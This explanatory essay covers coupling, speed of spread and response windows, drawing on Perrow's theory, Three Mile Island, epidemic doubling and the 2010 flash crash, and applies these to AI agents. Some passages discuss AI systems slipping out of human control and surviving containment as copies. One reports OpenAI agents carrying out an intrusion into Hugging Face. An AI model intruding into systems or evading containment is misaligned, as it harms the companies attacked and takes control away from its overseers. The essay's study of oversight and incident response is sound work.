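# Tight coupling, speed of spread and the time available to recover from AI failures

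## How fast harm spreads and how long a response takes

When one part of a system fails, the damage depends on how fast the harm spreads and how fast someone can step in. Engineers and epidemiologists have studied this relation for decades, and people who study failures of artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow from their work. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some AI systems could slip out of human control faster than people can make decisions. He uses trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors as models for a response.

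Two dam disasters show how warning time affects the harm done. In 1963 a landslide fell into the reservoir behind the Vaiont dam in Italy and pushed a wave over the top into the valley below. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, which sets out the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, the people there had no warning and 3,000 died (most counts are nearer 2,000). When the Teton dam in Idaho gave way in 1976, people downstream had a few hours' warning and only a few died. A few hours was enough time to move people out of the way, but not to repair the dam.

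### Tight and loose coupling

A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A loosely coupled system has slack, delays or substitutes that let one part fail while the rest carries on. *Accidents, Normal* lists the features of each. In a tightly coupled system, the work cannot wait, the steps have one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those designed in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or find a substitute that no designer had planned for. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, says that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has started.

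A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed part, and its failure causes others in a sequence called a cascade. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can take an absent lecturer's class, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision some time after making it. Coupling can also change with design. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. Perrow was most worried about systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex, meaning that their parts tend to affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect or cannot see.

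### The parts of a response

Response time has three parts. Detection time runs from the start of a failure until an automatic safeguard or someone able to act recognises it. Decision latency runs from then until someone with authority orders action. The third part is the time the action takes to work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how an AI catastrophe could unfold, gives a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene). It adds that the steps can overlap and that people don't need a full explanation before intervening.

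The response window for a given harm is the time from the start of a failure until no available action can prevent or undo that harm. Responders contain a failure when their response time is shorter than this window.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses essentially this test in its guidance on what plant operators can do during a fire. The time window runs from the start of the event until an action would no longer help, typically because the reactor core or a component has been irreversibly damaged. Analysts subtract the delay before operators acknowledge an alarm or other cue. The action is feasible if the remaining time is longer than the crew needs to diagnose the problem, decide what to do, fetch tools, walk to the equipment and operate it.

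In one of the NRC's illustrations, crews have six hours to set a valve, and the cue to do so arrives after 90 minutes. The quickest crews then need 15 to 20 minutes and the slowest need 35, so even the slowest finish within 125 minutes. The NRC advises analysts to plan on the 35 minutes when time is short. If the window were two hours, the quick crews would finish with at least ten minutes to spare and the slowest would finish five minutes late.

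Process engineers use a similar concept to the response window, called process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* uses an international standard's definition, the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The response window can be longer, because people can sometimes undo a harm after it has happened. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, reports a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. He regards the figure as a judgement about how much caution is appropriate. Some margin seems necessary, because the response time and the process safety time are both estimates, and an overrun of a few minutes can be enough to lose the plant.

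A circuit breaker saves time by halting a process automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to decide. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, partly because power grids, exchanges and reactors already have similar devices and the proposal would meet little political resistance. He thinks they are generally unsuitable for emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would itself cause a disaster.

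Some decision latency is useful because it gives people time to check the information they act on. A fire in a nuclear plant can damage cables and produce false readings, and the NRC's guidance warns that such a reading is more likely to mislead operators who must respond at once than operators whose procedure calls for a check first. At worst, the misled operators shut down a working pump. Checking is worthwhile if it leaves enough time to respond, and the time available depends on how the harm grows.

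### The window when harm doubles

Many harms feed on themselves. Each infected person infects others, and each compromised computer attacks more computers. In the simplest case the number of things affected doubles at a regular interval, the doubling time. Call the starting number N0 and the doubling time T. After t days the number has doubled t/T times, so

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T).

Let K be the largest number that responders can handle, whether that means hospital beds, contact tracers or engineers who can clean infected machines. The window closes when N(t) reaches K. Setting the two equal, dividing by N0 and taking the logarithm to base 2 (which simply counts doublings) gives

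window = T × log2(K/N0).

Suppose one thing is affected at the start, the number affected doubles every three days, and responders can handle up to 1,000. Going from 1 to 1,000 takes just under ten doublings, so responders have about 30 days before the number exceeds what they can handle. The table shows how this time varies when one or more of these numbers change.

| Affected at the start (N0) | Capacity (K) | Doubling time (T) | Window |
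|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 days | 29.9 days |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 days | 39.9 days |
| 8 | 1,000 | 3 days | 20.9 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 days | 14.9 days |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 days | 29.9 days |

If cases double every three days, increasing response capacity tenfold adds only about ten days, because a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings. Halving the doubling time halves the time available to respond. To regain the lost two weeks through capacity alone, responders would have to be able to handle a million cases instead of a thousand.

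The three-day figure is realistic. In *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days before governments imposed social distancing. They pointed out that even the immense effort of doubling a region's hospital capacity would gain only three days.

Pellis and colleagues also found that control measures typically took about nine days to show an effect. In the worked example, with N counting confirmed cases, nine days is three doublings, so officials who want to stay below 1,000 cases have to act by day 21, at about 125 cases. That is a hard decision to make, because on day 15, when half the time has passed, there are only 32 cases and responders are using about 3 per cent of their capacity. On day 27 they still have almost half of it free, and three days later they have none. Pellis and colleagues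 found that officials in country after country misjudged the small early numbers and realised too late what was coming.

Poor detection makes the problem worse because it leads officials to underestimate N0. The error is easy to miss because, if they see a constant fraction of the cases, the curve they plot still has the right slope and gives the correct doubling time. But if they see only one case in eight, they are three doublings further along than they think. At three days per doubling, they have already lost nine days of the window.

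In practice, crossing K can change the growth itself, which the formula does not account for. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) models contact tracing in a country the size of Germany after a sudden influx of 4,000 undetected infections. When tracers could keep up with 718 newly observed cases a day, the outbreak settled down again. When their limit was 470, tracing fell behind and the spread accelerated. (Capacity here is a number of new cases per day instead of a total, but the formula still applies as long as N0 and K are in the same units.) *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* reports a similar break in another model, where the share of people eventually infected jumped from close to zero to about half the population once the epidemic exceeded testing capacity. Both are simulations with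 a hard cap built in, and real health services probably fail more unevenly, but it is plausible that a response achieves far more in the last few days before the window closes than in the first few after it.

### When delay costs less

Plenty of harms do not double. Sachto and Walcer (2022), in *Anatomy of an Incident*, a guide for people who run online services, use the example of a leaking roof with a bucket under the drip. If the rain is steady, the leak adds the same amount of water each hour, and the window is the spare capacity divided by the rate:

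window = (K − N0) / rate.

A harm that adds 33 cases a day reaches 1,000 in about 30 days, as the exponential one does. But adding capacity gives responders much more extra time when the harm is steady. If capacity rises to 10,000 cases, the steady harm takes about 300 days to fill it, and the exponential harm takes 40. A three-day delay at the end of the window adds about 100 cases if the harm is steady and 1,000 if it is doubling. Doubling the steady harm's daily rate, or halving the exponential harm's doubling time, cuts the window in half.

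Other harms stop by themselves. If a factory ships one contaminated batch of 400 jars and the illness does not pass from person to person, the harm is limited to those 400 jars, however slowly the factory reacts. A responder who can handle 1,000 cases never runs out of capacity, although each day of delay may still mean more people eating from the jars. A limit only helps if it is low enough. An epidemic also stops when it runs short of people to infect, but in the testing model above that happened at about half the population. When the limit is that high, early growth looks just like doubling, so responders cannot tell from the first few weeks whether the harm will stop by itself.

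### Stopping, repairing and preventing

The containment test covers only the first of three jobs, which is stopping the spread. The other two are repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. With the leaking roof, the householder has to put a bucket in place within minutes to keep more water off the floor. They then have perhaps a few days to dry the boards before they rot. To prevent a repeat, they have to mend the roof before the next rain, and they can't control when that comes.

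Sachto and Walcer tell engineers to reduce the effect on users first and look for the cause afterwards. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate a computer for someone, applies the same priority in its grading. An agent is marked down for running several diagnostic tools before cutting a malicious connection, because ransomware or data theft can escalate in seconds or minutes. Killing the process, revoking access or disconnecting the machine can contain the harm, but none of these steps recovers a file that a thief has already copied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the point more generally: stopping the source can prevent further damage and still leave the earlier consequences in place. Repair therefore has its own deadline, which depends on how long the damage can be left. If the harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can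 undo it at an acceptable cost in the time that matters, that deadline may have passed before anyone noticed the failure.

Preventing a repeat is usually the slowest part of a response, and the easiest to put off once the incident is over. Google's *Incident Management Guide* recommends a written review after each incident to find the most effective fixes, with agreed deadlines because the fixes then compete with other work for the team's time. Software may shorten this part. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling incidents caused by AI agents, contains the incident, recovers from it and then writes a new rule against the same mistake while the agent is still running. Its evaluation timed the rule-writing separately from the recovery. Security teams, by contrast, often take days to months to handle ordinary breaches.

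Responders can also make the mistake of lifting containment too early. Gruetzemacher separates containing an AI system from threat neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the containment. He argues that if responders reopen the network while copies of the system survive, they return to the conditions they started from. They may even have less time to respond than they did at first. In the worked example, if 125 of the affected things are still active when the restrictions end, the number reaches 1,000 in nine days.

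## Three Mile Island and Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in which more than half of a reactor's core melted. For well over an hour, the operators could have saved the core by closing one valve. They did not close it because they did not know that another valve was open.

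### The first hours of the accident

The reactor heated water under high pressure. That water passed its heat to a separate supply, the feedwater, which boiled and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the reactor's own water circuit, kept the pressure steady.

At about 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically. With less heat leaving the reactor, its water grew hotter and the pressure rose. According to the preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened within six seconds to let off pressure. Within twelve seconds the reactor had shut itself down. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 per cent of the normal heat, so the core needed cooling.

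Backup feedwater pumps started as designed, but closed valves blocked both lines they fed, probably because workers had left the two valves shut after a test two days earlier. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light. Another operator found the problem and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it took up the crew's attention.

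The relief valve did far more damage. It should have closed after about 13 seconds, when the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out of the reactor circuit. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. The light went off when that power did, and the operators assumed the valve had shut.

After two minutes the pressure was so low that emergency pumps switched on automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel holding the core had no water gauge, because in normal operation it was always full. Staff judged the water over the core from the level in the pressurizer. But as the pressure fell, water around the core boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its gauge read high while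 the core was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control. So about four and a half minutes in, they stopped one emergency pump, and they soon reduced the flow from the other (accounts differ on when, and by how much).

There were other clues. The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the crew were used to readings of about 198°F, because some valve there always leaked a little, and they attributed the higher temperature to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm showed water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. It was one of more than a hundred alarms in the first minutes, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

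Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam mixed with water. The operators shut down two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to protect them from damage, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. According to the NRC's chronology, the core started to heat up between an hour and three-quarters and two hours after the accident began. At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes in, the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. They did not restore a strong flow of emergency water for almost another hour, and stable cooling returned only after about 16 hours.

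By about 6 a.m. it was too late to prevent core damage. Once somebody suspected the valve, deciding and acting took minutes at most, so nearly all of the response time was spent detecting the problem. The automatic safeguard had detected low pressure and acted within two minutes, but operators overrode it. The NRC therefore told plants of this design to leave the emergency pumps running until specified conditions held, such as 20 minutes of operation with the water at least 50 degrees below its boiling point. It also told them not to rely on the pressurizer level alone.

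The accident did little harm outside the plant. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and it reports no detectable health effects.

### The two axes

*Accidents, Normal* counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could have handled any of the four easily on its own. Perrow attributes the accident to the plant being both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He treats these as separate properties that a system can have in any combination.

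In a linear system, the opposite of a complex one, parts affect one another in an expected order and a failure is easy to see and understand. A stoppage halfway down an assembly line does not combine in a surprising way with a fault near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can disturb the other. Complex systems also tend to have parts that serve several functions, controls that affect one another, and instruments that, like the valve light and the pressurizer gauge, measure something other than what the operator needs to know.

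| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: people can see what broke but cannot isolate it | Nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing: a fault is obvious and the work can wait | University: surprises are common, but people can postpone, substitute or reverse |

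Perrow calls an accident caused by unexpected interactions a system accident. Most accidents, in any cell of the table, are component failure accidents. In these, a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, and the harm follows in a foreseeable way. He calls system accidents "normal" because their possibility is inherent in the system, even if they rarely happen.

### The argument for inevitability

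Perrow starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes. Designers know this and add safeguards against the failures they can foresee.

Perrow's next premise is that nobody can foresee all the ways in which failures combine in a complex system. A plant with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to plan for, 499,500 possible pairs and more than 41 billion possible groups of four. Most of these combinations would have no notable effect, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that would.

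When a dangerous combination occurs, the operators do not recognise it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow writes that they usually assume something they understand is happening and act on that assumption. At Three Mile Island they acted as if there was too much water. In a tightly coupled system, the failure spreads before operators can discover such a mistake. Perrow concludes that such a system, if it runs long enough, will have a serious accident that neither training nor better equipment could have prevented.

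"Inevitable" can mean two things here. The first is that any accident with a fixed chance above zero will almost certainly happen eventually, which is true of dams as well as reactors. If each of 100 plants has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, there will be about one accident per century on average. If the chance is one in 1,000, there will be about one per decade. Perrow's distinctive claim is the second, that complexity and tight coupling stop engineers from reducing the chance to a level that people would accept. That claim has to be judged on evidence about real plants.

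In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in US nuclear plants before Three Mile Island. He expected about sixteen more in the next five years, when the plants would together add some 400 years of operation. That is one for every 25 years that a plant runs. His forecast includes near accidents, so the absence of later meltdowns would not refute it. But the NRC still calls Three Mile Island the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, and credits changes made afterwards with a large improvement in safety. Four decades without a worse accident suggest that the accident rate can fall a long way even in the category of system that worried Perrow most.

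### Redundancy and authority

The usual way to make a system safer is to add a backup. If one device fails once in 100 times, two will fail together once in 10,000, provided no single cause can disable both. Three Mile Island had two backup feedwater lines, but if a single test left the valves on both lines shut, the second line gave no protection against that mistake.

Perrow adds that a backup is another part that can fail and interact with the rest of the system. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, extended this point and argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. Backups can also encourage people to take greater risks because they feel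 protected.

A backup helps overall if it prevents more accidents than it causes. The Fermi case, in which a backup caused an accident, shows that engineers need to count both kinds, but none of this shows that redundancy usually makes things worse.

Perrow also thinks the two properties call for opposite ways of organising authority. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity favours letting local operators decide, because only they are close enough to make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He doubts an organisation can do both, and he found that risky systems tended to err towards central control.

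The closing of the backup valve at Three Mile Island does not fit this neatly. By one account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it. By another, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked about the valve during a conference call. One operator also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. If either of the first two accounts is right, the help came from someone who had not spent two hours believing that the reactor had too much water.

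Perrow's policy conclusion applies only to systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. He would abandon some of these, scale others back sharply and redesign the rest to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He does not claim that every system accident becomes a catastrophe. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions, such as wind blowing in a dangerous direction or a crowd of people nearby with no warning, were missing.

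### Organisations that rarely fail

A group of researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. Karlene Roberts, one of the group, suggested that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. The group credited these safety records to constant training, learning from near misses, backups and a shared commitment to safety. They also thought these organisations were centralised and decentralised at once, which Perrow had said might be impossible.

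Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, disagree with both camps, but they think this reply doesn't address the kind of system Perrow described. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that barely interact and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The high reliability researchers had reported that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues add that accidents are more common in carrier landings than in many other high-risk activities.

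If Perrow's defenders can always explain a safe system by saying it must be loosely coupled, no safe system could ever count against his theory. *Accidents, Normal* lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems, yet it also uses air traffic control as an example of a system that became looser. A fair test would classify systems before looking at their accident records. Sagan's study came closer to this, because he applied both theories to the same set of nuclear weapons incidents. He found the high-reliability account inadequate, though one military system is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

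### Pessimism, reliability and safety

Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling raise risk. They reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are therefore inevitable because, in their view, the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous action. Some of these changes make a system simpler. Designers can also limit the harm from accidents without foreseeing every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

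They also separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. They mainly accuse high-reliability researchers of confusing the two. They criticize Perrow more narrowly, for concentrating on accidents that start with a failure, since accidents can also happen when every component works as intended. Three Mile Island did involve failures, but the distinction still helps explain it, because the operators uncovered the core by reliably following their training.

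Perrow and Dulac and colleagues all recommend simpler, more loosely coupled designs, but they disagree about what such designs sacrifice. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, decoupled systems can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow thinks that some processes need their complexity and that owners want the efficiency of tight coupling. *Accidents, Normal* cites Canadian reactors that are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. If owners will not pay for the safer design, an accident that engineers could prevent may still happen, and its cause would be more economic than technical.

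### Warnings that nobody acted on

Another objection is that ordinary measures could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Operators there also cut the emergency water because the pressurizer level was rising. The plant was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and the operators found the open valve before the core was damaged.

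After investigating, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer proposed warning every plant with this equipment not to cut the water too early. His memo moved slowly up through the company. When a colleague finally asked the manager responsible about it at a water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem", and the colleague could not tell which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning soon after the Three Mile Island accident, 19 months after the memo was first written.

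The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reached a similar view of the regulator in *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations. It found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand and that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting.

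Perrow's 1981 article argues that warnings stand out only in retrospect. Plants sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events each year, and no operator could remember them all and pick the right one in an emergency. He adds that although each plant was tightly coupled, the industry was loosely coupled, so a lesson learned in Ohio did not reach Pennsylvania. Connecting everyone more closely would give them all more messages than they could handle.

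This argument fits vague warnings well but fits the memo poorly, because the memo described a specific mistake and proposed a simple instruction to prevent it. Perrow's theory explains why the crew could not work out what was happening at 4:05 in the morning, but not why nobody had told them about the mistake in the preceding year and a half. True system accidents also account for few of the best-known disasters. *Accidents, Normal* itself classes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes.

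### Where AI systems fall on the two axes

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of the time in the same cell as universities, as complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected future systems to move towards the nuclear plant's cell. They built on earlier applications of Perrow's theory to AI by Maas in 2018 and Chan in 2021, and added two properties. AI is easily available, so failures can start anywhere in the world, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar settings.

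"AI" is too broad a category to put in one cell, however. The placing depends on what surrounds the model, as three arrangements show.

| Arrangement | Interactions | Coupling | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot whose answers a person reads | Obscure inside the model, few outside it | Loose if the reader checks | University |
| Agent with credentials | More complex with each connected service | Depends on whether actions can wait or be undone | Between university and nuclear plant |
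| Many agents sharing services | Complex, with common parts and feedback | Tight unless designers add limits | Nuclear plant |

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until its reader acts on it, and the reader can wait, ask again or look elsewhere. This slack helps only if people use it. Bianchi and colleagues mention a man who was arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The people who acted on the translation did not catch the error in time.

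An agent with credentials holds the passwords or keys that let it act in other systems, for example by sending payments or deleting files. The coupling is loose if the agent works on a copy of the files and a person approves the result. If it changes the live database directly, the next program may use the wrong data within seconds. Its operator may also have the same problem as the crew with the valve light, because a log of the agent's commands does not show what those commands did.

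When many agents share services, one faulty service can mislead them all, and each agent's output can become another's input. The OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, belong in this row. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents that rely on and trust one another so much that errors or bad habits spread through the group. Perrow's use of coupling is different and concerns slack and time. Agents that trust one another completely but exchange messages once a day are strongly coupled in the paper's sense, yet they leave people plenty of time to step in.

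An ordinary AI program has no equivalent of a reactor's decay heat, so stopping it usually ends its activity at once, except for any copies running elsewhere.

### What the theory adds

Many AI failures that people call normal accidents are component failures in Perrow's sense. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, wrong answers are expected and the harm from relying on them is foreseeable. Bianchi and colleagues say that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, although *Accidents, Normal* does not count it as a system accident. Before calling an AI failure a normal accident, an investigator should be able to say which parts interacted and why nobody could have expected the interaction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise asks for an account of the relevant interactions in any particular deployment.

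Some recent work uses the theory more as background. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites Perrow but argues that developers come to accept unsafe practices because no disaster has followed so far. This argument is about habits and incentives, so it would also apply to a simple, loosely coupled system.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the theory by matching methods to kinds of risk. He recommends traditional risk management where harm follows a direct path, as when someone uses a model to help make a weapon. Where harm arises from feedback and interaction, he recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how a whole system is controlled and can find hazards even when no part has failed.

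Perrow's treatment of redundancy also applies to the common practice in AI of having one model check another. Kroll and colleagues object to treating guard models and filters as if they made the whole system safe. A checker trained on the same data as the first model may miss the same errors, and it would then add little, much like the second feedwater line.

Perrow's dilemma about authority also applies to AI agents. A company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses may be able to cut off every agent at once, but staff at one business are more likely to know that an action there is wrong. Those staff therefore need the power to stop their own agents without asking permission, and the supplier needs a way to notice when several businesses stop their agents at the same time.

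The most direct use of the theory is to look for places to add slack. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen before a language model operates a car's controls, which loosens the coupling without changing the model. But confirmation slows the work. If an agent takes an action every two seconds and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, checking an hour of the agent's work takes five hours. An operator will be tempted to remove the screen or click through it without reading, and either choice tightens the coupling again.

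## Trading programs: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital in 2012

Financial markets faced this problem before AI agents did, because trading programs send orders far faster than a person can approve them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital spent 45 minutes trading shares that no customer had asked for, which cost the firm more than $460 million. An automatic rule halted trading at the lowest point of the flash crash, but Knight had no such rule and its staff had to find the fault themselves.

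### The flash crash

The US regulators of share trading (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC) reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the report's summary.

Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. Buyers had also become scarce for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Buy orders waiting on the exchange fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

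At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes. When the company had placed an order at least as large within the previous year, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

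The program treated volume as a sign of how much buyers could absorb. That assumption failed because of high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long. They probably bought the first contracts from the fund and soon wanted to resell them. With few other buyers around, they sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All of those trades counted as volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9 per cent rule sells about 900 in the next one. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the total reaches 50,000, the rule sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

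By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was close to its level before the drop.

The fall had meanwhile spread to ordinary shares because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. At about 2:45, the systems of many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares paused because prices had moved past preset limits. Staff then had to work out whether the price data were wrong and whether there was terrible news they had not yet heard. Some firms bought less and others left the market. Many small investors had standing orders to sell if a price dropped below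 a certain level, and there were now almost no buyers for those shares. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These were placeholder prices, which dealers post far from the real value because they must quote at all times.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold at prices within 10 per cent of their 2:40 level. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, which according to CNNMoney (2010) briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, and closed 348 points down.

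### Why a five-second pause could work

The CME's safeguard watches for stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a certain level. One stop order to sell can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, starting a cascade. For the E-mini, the safeguard halted trading when a cascade was about to move the price more than six index points, or about half a per cent. During the pause, traders could add, change or withdraw orders but could not trade. The exchange then reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day.

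Five seconds was long enough for trading firms' programs to place new orders before the auction. The pause also removed the reward for being first. In continuous trading, a firm that sells a moment before the others gets a better price, so they all hurry. An auction gives everyone the same price, so a slower buyer loses nothing by waiting for it. Most importantly, nothing had happened to the companies in the index that afternoon to justify the sudden drop, so their shares were a bargain and buyers had a reason to return. A pause would help much less if a share price had fallen for a good reason, such as a company losing its main factory.

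The mutual fund's program kept running throughout. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while the price was rising. The price therefore recovered because buyers returned, not because the big order had ended.

A single event can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause, and cheap contracts might have attracted buyers anyway. But the price had dropped 1.7 per cent in the 15 seconds before the pause, and only an automatic rule could have stopped trading that quickly. An official would have needed longer to notice the drop, decide to close the market and close it.

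### Fast traders and the disputed sell order

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with records that identify the accounts behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on the day of the crash, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, concludes that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

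High-frequency traders also behaved on 6 May much as they had on calmer days, running down their holdings at a rate that would halve them in about 140 seconds. But this behaviour did more damage when buyers were scarce. High-frequency traders are much more likely than slower dealers to take the last 100 contracts available at the current price, just before the price moves. This normally makes the price move slightly sooner, but on 6 May it made each step down come faster. The slower dealers were holding contracts that were losing value, so they cut their holdings about twice as fast as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash without causing it.

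Their finding fits Dulac and colleagues' point that an accident can happen when every component works as intended. The sell program, the fast traders and the firms' own safety pauses all worked as designed. The evidence still calls for some caution, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of this paper, so the two are not independent confirmation of each other. The trading records are also confidential, and the paper warns that other researchers will probably never be able to check the results.

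The fund's order is more controversial. In a statement reproduced in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), the CME's owner objected to the regulators' conclusions, describing the order as a genuine hedge by an investor with a $75 billion portfolio and denying that the E-mini caused the crash. The CME ran the E-mini market, so it had an interest in denying this. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trading and found that half of its orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. In 2015 US authorities also accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016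 to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea did not settle how much they had moved the market that afternoon.

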